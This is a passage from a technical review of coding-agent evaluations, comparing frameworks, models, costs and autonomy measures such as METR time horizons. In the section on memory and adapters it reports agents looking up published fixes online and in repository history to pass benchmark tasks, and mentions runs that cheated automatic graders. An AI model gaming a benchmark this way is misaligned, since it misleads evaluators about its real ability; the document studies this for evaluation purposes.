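On the hard tasks, reruns and framework swaps both had a median flip rate of 13%, or about six tasks. Changing the model flipped 26%. Equal flip rates don't prove that two frameworks are equally good, because six flips could all favour one framework or cancel out.

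Liu and Han therefore checked whether a framework kept winning the same tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which a pair of frameworks disagreed about a task in both runs. The same framework won both times in 5 cases, and the winner changed in 7, which is close to what chance would produce. They also compared which files the agents edited, dividing the number of files that both attempts edited by the number that either edited. The average was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for framework swaps and 0.74 for model swaps. Twelve cases are too few to rule out a modest tendency for a framework to keep winning the same tasks, but the file comparison also suggests that swapping frameworks changes little more than a rerun does. The CORE-Bench results lacked this check, so it was unclear how much of the disagreement between frameworks in that benchmark was due to luck.

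The number of flips also limits what an experiment can detect. When two frameworks attempt the same tasks, a task that both pass or both fail gives no evidence about which is better, so a paired comparison uses only the disagreements. If the frameworks are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. The chance that six disagreements all favour the same framework is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%, which is below the usual 5% threshold for significance. With five disagreements the chance is about 6%, so a comparison needs at least six to reach that threshold.

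With 45 tasks and a flip rate of about 14%, around six disagreements are expected, and the result would barely be significant even if all six favored the same side. At this flip rate, an experiment with 45 tasks has a statistical power of only about 50% for a 13-point gap, meaning it would detect a real gap of that size about half the time. With 445 tasks, there are about 62 disagreements, a split of 40 to 22 is enough for significance, and the power to detect a 5-point gap is 80%.

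These numbers help in interpreting two smaller studies. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three frameworks on 50 command-line tasks, running each combination once. The gaps between frameworks were 0 to 8 points. The largest was with MiniMax M2.5, which solved 38% of the tasks in Goose and 46% in each of the other two frameworks. That is a difference of four tasks, which a rerun could easily produce. The paper's table of failures lists fewer solved tasks and would make the largest gap ten points, still only five tasks.

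*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the common belief that models work best in their own vendor's framework. Most of the 80 tasks came from private company code, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training, and the rest were recent programming-contest problems. Each combination of model and framework attempted every task twice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's framework and 50.0% in deepagents, which works with many companies' models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's framework and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% interval for the vendor framework's advantage runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Claude and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so the vendor's framework could still be several points better or worse.

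Arjmandi's tasks are also unusual. In a trial run on 256 tasks, the two vendors' agents disagreed on 24, and Arjmandi included all 24 in the final 80. This provides more disagreements to study, but the pass rates are not typical of the company's work.

### One framework that trails by 9 points and leads by 14

The clearest framework effect in Liu and Han's experiment is OpenCode's lower pass rate with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. OpenCode passed 70.1% of the tasks, compared with 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. The trajectories suggest that the gap comes from how the frameworks handle overlong responses. Qwen sometimes reasons for so long that it reaches the limit for a single response, about 32,000 tokens. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way and 33 of them failed, nearly all without any change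 to the code. Claude Code hit its limit in 52 attempts, but only one of them ended there, and 69% of the 52 passed.

To test this explanation, Liu and Han added Claude Code's prompt to OpenCode and reran it on 41 tasks that it had failed in this way. The average pass rate was 63% with the prompt, but unmodified OpenCode passed 59% when rerun on the same tasks. Nearly all of the improvement came from trying again, since a model that exceeds the limit once may not do so the next time. In another test, on 73 tasks, quadrupling the limit raised passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which is not quite statistically significant. The limit probably explains part of OpenCode's loss, and the rest remains unexplained.

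With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did best. It passed 27 of the hard tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, an average gap of 14 percentage points. This gap is weaker evidence than the loss with Qwen because it is the largest of 21 gaps on the hard tasks, and the largest of many noisy measurements usually overstates the true value. On the 445 easier tasks, the two frameworks were less than 2 points apart.

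The effect of switching off a model's reasoning also depended on the framework. Without reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost 11 points on the hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent but gained 2 or 3 in the other frameworks. One possible reason is that these frameworks' extra instructions and tools make up for the missing reasoning.

### What a framework adds to the bill

Frameworks with nearly equal pass rates can cost very different amounts to run. The table shows the average cost of one attempt at vendors' list prices, in yuan for the Chinese models and dollars for Claude. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash row averages two runs, and the other rows use the first run.

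| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | ¥1.81 | ¥0.97 | ¥0.56 | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview, hard | ¥2.86 | ¥4.13 | ¥2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, easier | ¥0.143 | ¥0.148 | ¥0.147 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

Most of the cost comes from repetition. At every step, the framework sends the model its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the history so far. Roughly,

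total input = steps × (standing text + average history)

The standing text is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took 88 steps and sent about 75,000 tokens per step, or 6.6 million per task. OpenCode took 55 steps and sent about 35,000 tokens per step, or 1.9 million per task. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite its short standing text, because it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and its history kept growing.

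With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost more than OpenCode but did not perform detectably better. Over two runs, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts at ¥4.28 per solved task, and OpenCode passed 36 of 90 at ¥1.36.

Vats and Golev report a much larger difference. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1.15 million, about 40 times as many. The figure for Goose is hard to believe. Its total, spread over all 50 attempts at an average of 18 turns each, comes to roughly 750 tokens per turn. In Liu and Han's experiment, even mini-SWE-agent's opening request averaged about 1,400 tokens, before any history had built up. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a different field in the logs, which very probably leaves out most of the repeated input. They consider the ratio robust because Goose reports a total. OpenCode and OpenHands count tokens in the same way,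 and OpenCode used only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many as OpenHands.

Arjmandi had to correct a similar error. Providers store text that a framework sends repeatedly and charge less for reading it again. Some software counts these cached tokens as part of the input, and some reports them separately. Arjmandi's program assumed they were separate and added them to deepagents' total, which already included them. If a run had 1,000 input tokens, including 950 read from or written to the cache, the program recorded 1,950.

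Arjmandi withdrew the original cost ratios of 2.6 and 1.8. In the corrected figures, a solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in deepagents as in Anthropic's framework, and 1.2 times as much as in OpenAI's. The OpenAI cost estimate is within 4% of the amount deducted from the account. On the Anthropic account, 58 runs left no usage record. Depending on which framework those runs used, the true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, so it is unclear which framework was cheaper with Opus.

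Deepagents was also slower. With Opus, it reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts, compared with one for Anthropic's framework. In 11 of those 32, the code already passed the tests when time ran out. A benchmark that grades the files gives these 11 attempts full marks, even though a programmer would still have been waiting for the agent to finish.

A tight token limit can turn a difference in token use into a difference in pass rates. In one run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three frameworks passed about 83% of the easier tasks. Liu and Han then counted every attempt that used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, which left Claude Code with a pass rate of 53.5%, OpenCode with 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent with 33.7%. Agents working under an enforced limit might have used fewer tokens, so the gaps could be smaller in practice.

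### Memory, adapters and the published fix

Teams that test different frameworks usually also use different computers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model in the same framework on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings that differed only in their limits on memory and processing power. The strictest setting shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended amount, and the loosest had no limit. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

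Increasing resources up to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the pass rate hardly changed, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. With further increases, the pass rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent was solving tasks it could not solve before. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up a small machine's memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and don't need the packages, so the memory limit can change which model looks better.

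On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead under 3 points unless they know the setups matched. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set its limits and gives every task eight hours, so leading models rarely run out of time. Its developers had already revised 28 tasks for version 2.1. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the largest gains came on tasks where agents had failed because of changes in outside software, unsuitable resource limits or faulty instructions.

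Technical problems can also remove tasks from a benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. Each model's full score could lie anywhere in a 4.6-point range, depending on how it would have done on the other 23 tasks.

A framework also needs an adapter, the code that gives it the benchmark's tasks and collects its results. Liu and Han cite a study, Claw-SWE-bench, in which one framework scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have blamed the framework for the adapter's shortcomings. Liu and Han found a smaller problem of this kind in their own setup. OpenCode downloads its file-search program on first use, which fails without internet access. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenCode passed five fewer of the 45 hard tasks in this setup,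 though some of that could be luck. For the main runs, they installed the program in advance.

Liu and Han cut off internet access because agents in early runs had looked up the published fixes. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 of 439 early attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never went online. Liu and Han discarded all the results from these early runs.

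Newer Claude models look up fixes far more often. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, reports an audit by Cursor, which makes coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another set of bug-fixing tasks, and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Most found it on the web, and some in the repository's history, which included later changes. When Cursor blocked both sources, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while that of the older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

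Opus 4.8 could evidently solve most of the tasks for which it had retrieved fixes without looking them up. It had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks (0.63 × 87.1%), yet its score fell by only 14 points. Jain reports that agents tried to find the fix more often when the instructions told them to keep working without stopping. A framework could therefore gain several points from a web tool or such instructions without helping the model write better code.

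### Gaps of 30 points in other experiments

Random variation between runs can explain many published gaps of a few points, but not the largest ones. In *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted each task four times, and some models still scored more than 30 points higher in one framework than in another. The table shows average pass rates on 45 SWE-bench tasks.

| Model | Codex | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI |
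|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.7% | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 10.6% | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% |

These may well be the hard tasks that Liu and Han used, because SWE-bench Verified has exactly 45 tasks in its two hardest groups. The one configuration that clearly appears in both studies, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode, scored 22% in one and 24% in the other. The biggest gaps come from MiniMax and Kimi in Codex and DeepAgents, and Liu and Han tested none of these four. The small average differences they found therefore apply to three well-developed frameworks and the models they chose, and another pairing can still perform much worse.

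Errors in running the agent account for part of these gaps. Zhang and colleagues recorded how often each agent finished normally and produced output the grader could use, whether or not it was correct. On the SWE-bench tasks, Kimi did this about 15 points more often in OpenCode and Pi CLI than the model's and frameworks' averages would predict, and 13 to 18 points less often in Codex and DeepAgents. But agents that finish properly more often don't always score higher. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day office work, Kimi finished properly every time in Codex but scored 12 out of 100, while in OpenCode it finished properly 88% of the time and scored 70.

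In some of the failed runs, Kimi's reasoning contained a planned action that the model never took. This happened in 40.5% of its ClawMark attempts in Pi CLI, where it scored 12. But those attempts scored almost as well as its other Pi CLI attempts, so this fault can't explain the low score.

Differences in tools can also produce large gaps. This may have happened on GAIA, where one framework had a web browser and the others had a search tool. In Liu and Han's experiment, every framework let the model run shell commands, which can replace most other tools. Liu and Han also removed tools from Claude Code to see how much Claude Opus 5 needed them. The model normally passed 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks. It passed 36 and 37 without the file-editing tools, and 34 without the shell. A strong model can apparently work around a missing tool on this kind of task, though a weaker one might not.

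Stronger models may also need less help from the framework. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest very little and those in the middle most. The strongest solved 103 tasks in OpenCode and 101 in mini-SWE-agent. The trend is plausible, but OpenCode's lead with the Qwen models shrank by only about ten tasks, which could be partly luck.

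The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent has to build a whole program that behaves like an existing one. In a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On all 200 tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.1 to 52.5, and scores in Claude Code were slightly higher still. Hu and colleagues suggest that fixing a bug usually follows a familiar routine and changes only a few files, while building a program takes much more planning and testing, so a capable model benefits more from the framework.

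They also added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time on ProgramBench. File tools raised the scores of these two models by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Helper agents with jobs such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's raised them by 5.9 and 4.5 points, but general-purpose helpers for design, coding and testing lowered them. The helpers that raised scores had been designed for this kind of task, so the gains may not carry over to other work.

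Arjmandi's near-zero average for Opus 4.8 may also hide an effect of task type. On the 61 tasks from company code, Anthropic's framework trailed deepagents by 9.0 points. On the 19 contest problems, it led by 23.7. Weighted by the number of tasks, these nearly cancel:

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2 points

If the type of task made no difference, a contrast this large would be very unlikely (p = 0.003). But Arjmandi chose this way of dividing the tasks after seeing the results, and 19 is a small number. GPT-5.5 solved every contest problem in both frameworks, so its results can't confirm the pattern.

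The same feature can help on one benchmark and hurt on another. Lewis found that shortening old results helped greatly when the model's context window was deliberately small. On ProgramBench, where Hu and colleagues allowed 350,000 tokens of context, their compression module cut the text sent to the model by 54% and 77% but lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. They think the module removed requirements and debugging notes that the model still needed.

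## Estimating autonomy from benchmark runs

Two measures are meant to estimate how hard a task can get before an agent becomes unreliable, which pass rates don't show. Wang and colleagues, who sorted 43 benchmarks by occupation, measure difficulty by the number of steps in a task and look for the most complex tasks that agents still complete reliably. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR's measure is better supported, though mostly for software tasks. Neither measure is enough to decide how much freedom an agent should have.

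### From mouse clicks to levels of complexity

An agent may fully automate a small task, such as programming a simple sorting method, but only help with a larger one, such as preparing a lecture on algorithms. Wang and colleagues therefore define autonomy relative to the task's complexity.

They start from the trajectories of agents' benchmark runs. A procedure groups an agent's low-level actions into steps that each have a goal, and groups those into larger steps. In one example, the agent clicks on various points of the screen. The procedure turns some of the clicks into the step "adjust title fonts and sizes" and others into "switch between color themes", and puts both under the larger step "edit layout and theme". The result is a tree, with the whole task at the top and the finest steps at the bottom. Then

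complexity of a task = number of finest steps beneath it

If "edit layout and theme" has only those two steps beneath it, its complexity is 2. Every step in the tree counts as a task in its own right, so one long run supplies many tasks at different levels. The procedure also marks each of them as a success or a failure, which gives a success rate for each level k:

SR(k) = successful tasks of complexity k ÷ all tasks of complexity k

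autonomy level = largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H

H is the success rate the user requires, for example 80%.

Wang and colleagues suggest using the result to decide what to delegate. Their example is implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm (a method for training a program by trial and error), a task with a complexity of 14. Agents succeed at it less than 80% of the time, so the user should split it into simpler parts, such as writing the loop that collects the program's experience.

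Splitting a task helps only if somebody checks the parts. If three subtasks each succeed 90% of the time and fail independently, all three succeed only 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). A user who catches and fixes mistakes after each part can raise that rate, but the agent is then no longer doing the whole task unaided.

The measure captures only one aspect of complexity. Wang and colleagues cite a 1986 analysis that also includes how much the parts of a task depend on each other and how much the situation changes during the task. They leave both out because benchmark descriptions rarely include this information. Filling in ten boxes on a form and revising a contract over ten rounds of negotiation could therefore be assigned the same level.

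To check the levels, Wang and colleagues had a language model compare descriptions of tasks from adjacent levels and judge whether the higher-level task was more complex. The model agreed with the step count in 82.6% of comparisons. Guessing would give about 50%, so the step count contains some information about complexity, but by the model's judgment it puts roughly one pair in six in the wrong order. The number of comparisons is unclear, because the paper mentions a sample of ten pairs and 82.6% is not a possible share of ten. No people judged the pairs. Wang and colleagues also conclude that tasks at the same level are about equally complex, but the check doesn't test this.

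A bigger problem is that the steps come from the agent's own run. One of the paper's level 4 examples is writing functions that load and prepare three datasets. A level 8 example is trying to find instructions for adjusting a language model in its README file, the introductory text that comes with software. Most people would expect the README search to be simpler, but it may have reached level 8 because the agent looked in many places.

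Suppose one agent finds the instructions in two steps and another takes eight steps without finding them. The measure records a success at level 2 and a failure at level 8, although both agents had the same task. Success would then appear to fall with complexity even if every task were equally hard. Wang and colleagues argue that their steps remove quirks of execution by merging repetitive actions. That should help when an agent clicks the same button five times, but not when it tries five different approaches that fail. Using one reference solution to set each task's step count for every agent would avoid the problem.

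### What the trajectories suggest about agents

Outside computing, business and office work, most benchmark tasks have a complexity of at most 6, so the benchmarks don't show how agents would do on longer legal or engineering tasks.

In software, where agents have by far the most tasks and do comparatively well, their success rate drops sharply as complexity rises. Some of that drop may occur because agents take more steps when they fail, which makes the failed tasks look more complex. But much of it is probably real, because METR finds a similar decline with a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the steps an agent takes.

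Agents reached higher levels of complexity on design tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture of a bathroom that a builder could not have used. The two evaluations may measure different things. Wang and colleagues' procedure checks whether the agent achieved each step's goal, while the judges of the freelance projects asked whether a client would accept the finished work.

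Agents did best at activities that involve mental processes or producing output. They did worse at finding information and dealing with people, particularly in simpler tasks. This weakness may be greater in simpler tasks because an agent that can't find what it needs gives up early, and its short run then counts as a simple task.

Wang and colleagues could compare frameworks and models fairly on only a few benchmarks, mostly coding ones such as SWE-bench. On these, the OpenHands framework outperformed SWE-agent, and Claude models outperformed GPT models, particularly on tasks of medium complexity. Wang and colleagues warn that the order may differ at other levels of complexity. Repeated runs in later coding experiments also showed that a small lead can easily come from luck.

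These results are dated. Wang and colleagues give no version numbers for the models, but their paper came out in March 2026, so the newest models it could include are from around the time of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Many of the runs are probably older, since they used whatever trajectories were available and several of the benchmarks date from 2022 to 2024. The ranking of Claude over GPT therefore applies to past models and is little help in choosing between current ones.

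### Levels that pass by luck

The formula for the autonomy level can skip over a failure. Suppose an agent has these success rates, and the user requires 0.80.

| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The formula returns 4, the largest level that passes. A user who concludes that the agent can handle everything up to level 4 will see it fail 30% of level-3 tasks. If the formula stopped before the first level that fails, it would return 2.

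The autonomy level is also 2 if we assume that the true success rate can't increase with complexity. If the two levels have the same number of tasks, the best estimate for both is then the average of their measured rates, 0.76, which is too low for either to pass.

Level 4 could easily have passed by chance. If an agent succeeds at four of five tasks, its observed rate is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.38 to 0.96. Wang and colleagues' verbal definition says the agent must exceed the threshold "with statistical confidence", but the formula omits this condition. Enforcing it would take many more tasks. For the lower end of a 95% interval to reach 0.80, an agent would have to succeed at 16 of 16 tasks, or at 56 of 62.

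Choosing the largest passing level makes the problem worse, because a single lucky level is enough. Take an agent whose true success rate is 60% at every level from 8 to 14, and suppose there are five tasks per level. At any one level, it has a 34% chance of succeeding at four or more. If luck at one level is independent of luck at another, the chance that at least one of the seven levels reaches 80% is

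1 − 0.663⁷ ≈ 0.94

The formula would therefore almost certainly give this agent an autonomy level of 8 or more, although its true success rate is below 80% at each of those levels. An agent is most likely to pass a level by luck when that level has few tasks, and there are few high-complexity tasks outside computing, business and office work.

### Two agents and a reversed comparison

Wang and colleagues compare domains by pooling all the available trajectories in each. Different agents ran on different benchmarks, so the mix of agents can vary from domain to domain. This table uses invented numbers to show how that can distort the comparison at a single level of complexity.

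| | Design tasks | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Weak agent | 4 of 10 (40%) | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| Both combined | 76 of 100 (76%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

Each agent scores 10 points higher on the legal tasks than on the design tasks. But design is 22 points ahead in the combined figures, because the strong agent did most of the design tasks and the weak agent did most of the legal ones. If the user requires a score of 75%, agents seem to be autonomous at this level in design but not in law.

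Weighting the two agents equally restores the right order, with 60% for design and 70% for law. This requires every agent to have run in every domain, which is seldom the case in public trajectories. The lead that Wang and colleagues found for design may be real, but it could also exist because stronger agents produced more of the design runs.

The same thing can happen with frameworks, for example if people tend to pair OpenHands with newer models than they use in SWE-agent.

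### How METR fits a time horizon

METR avoids some of these problems by choosing the tasks itself and setting the difficulty of each one before any agent attempts it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, not by how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually complete a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. A thousand one-hour maths problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next fault.

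The current statistics are in Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They analysed 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks. METR typically times about four skilled people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the times were unusable, so METR uses an expert's value.

Agents then attempt the tasks, usually six times each. Reviewers look for runs that cheated the automatic grader, and check that the agent had enough tokens to finish. METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

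log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side equals zero, or 2^(a/b).

For example, suppose an agent has even odds of success on a two-hour task, and every doubling of the human time halves its odds.

| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
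| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

This agent's 50% horizon is two hours, but its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The 80% horizon is more relevant to an employer who needs work to be right four times out of five. METR fits one curve to all the tasks, so lucky results on a few long tasks can't raise the horizon by themselves, although they can raise the autonomy level.

An agent with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can still succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR's example is GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the agent for those despite their length.

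### Human time against workflow steps

Wang and colleagues count steps with a goal instead of human time or the agent's actions. They argue that human time depends on the tester's ability as well as the task's difficulty, so the same task looks shorter when the tester is fast. They consider a count of the agent's actions little better, since one agent may need 50 clicks for something another does with a single command.

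The objection to measuring tasks by human time has some merit. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's timings were all too high or all too low by as much as people's times typically differ. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). With an error of that size, it could be as short as about 2 hours or as long as about 11.

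METR also leaves failed attempts out of its average, so a day spent on a task without finishing it doesn't raise the task's estimated length. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth trend is more trustworthy than any single value. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to better testers, which could bias even the growth rate.

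METR argues for measuring task length in human time partly because people can understand it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee, calls human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. A manager can make sense of "tasks that take an engineer five hours" but not "tasks of complexity 9". A task's length in human time also stays the same whichever agent attempts it, even if the agent takes unnecessary steps.

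The time a task takes people also predicts agents' success fairly well, at least in software. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the agents' results and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since today's leading models are far above that range, the flat stretch mainly affects how we interpret the progress of older ones. Nobody knows whether the relationship has another flat or steep stretch among tasks that take people weeks.

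Human time can be a poor guide on other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and success in understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of labour-market tasks. This makes sense, because some tasks that take people a long time are easy for a computer. A clerk may need a day to compare two lists of 10,000 names, which a short program can do in a second.

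Researchers can count workflow steps for any trajectory without first paying people to do the task, which let Wang and colleagues cover 43 benchmarks. But they haven't shown that the count predicts success on new tasks, and the count depends on the path the agent takes. METR's measure is better for comparing agents on software. For most other work, there isn't enough evidence for an employer to use either measure to decide how large a task to give an agent.

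### Current horizons and other kinds of work

METR's estimates have risen quickly, as these examples show.

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

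The last row comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, who report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. They used new, harder tasks with checkable answers, so the increase from 12 to 27 hours is partly due to the change of tasks.

METR needed the new tasks because it had too few long ones. *How to game the METR plot* noted that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models were improving in 2025. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, and Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for its horizon. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Longer tasks help, but having several people spend days on each is expensive, and Cotra notes that the human times for long tasks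 are more often guesses.

Horizons also depend on the framework. METR tries several frameworks for each new model on a small set of tasks and picks a suitable one, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the resulting horizons measure whole agents. Even a modest advantage from a framework can change the horizon a lot. If a framework raised the success rate of the invented agent with a two-hour horizon from 50% to 60% on two-hour tasks, its odds of success on those tasks would rise by half and its horizon would rise to three hours.

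In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated its estimates for 14 models using new tasks and new evaluation software. This is the closest its main series has come to testing whether the software affects the estimates. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. But the tasks and the software changed together, and the margins were wide, so a moderate effect of the software could have gone unnoticed.

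METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons also grew exponentially outside the original software and research tasks, but from very different starting points. In early results from that summer, the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about a hundredth of that for software, scientific questions or maths contests. When agents could do software tasks of an hour and a half, they would have managed about a minute of screen work. Those results are over a year old and the gap may have changed a great deal since, but METR still expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

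Even within AI research, results depend on how easily someone can check the work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks, and are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The models still do badly on some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

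METR lists other reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of someone's job. Its tasks are self-contained, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the project for years might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

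Two AI companies have measured horizons on their own internal work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with the METR horizons expected for the same models. At 80% success, the expected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The expected horizons are extrapolated from the models' scores on a general capability index, not measured by METR, so part of the gap could come from the extrapolation. A large gap is still plausible, because internal research projects have unclear goals and a lot of context that METR deliberately removes from its tasks.

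### Being able to finish and being allowed to act

Wang and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent can complete a task without direct human intervention. METR likewise measures what agents can do when left alone, and neither measures what agents are permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper argues that developers can choose this separately from what the agent is able to do.

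In one example, an agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and its user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. The agent, its tools and the request stay the same at all five levels of autonomy, and only the user's role changes.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps with searches and summaries |
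| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking the user for preferences and feedback |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks the user only in specified risky situations |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only monitor it |

An agent that does very well on benchmarks works at a low level of autonomy if it has to consult the user before every action. Feng and colleagues describe a much more limited agent, whose only tool is a calculator, that works at a high level because it runs in the background all day without supervision.

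Published scales differ on this point and sometimes use the same term differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several of them. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues ties higher autonomy to progress in general capability. One of its levels is "AI as a consultant", where the AI takes a substantial part but only when a person calls on it. In the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A company that claims "consultant-level autonomy" for its product could mean either.

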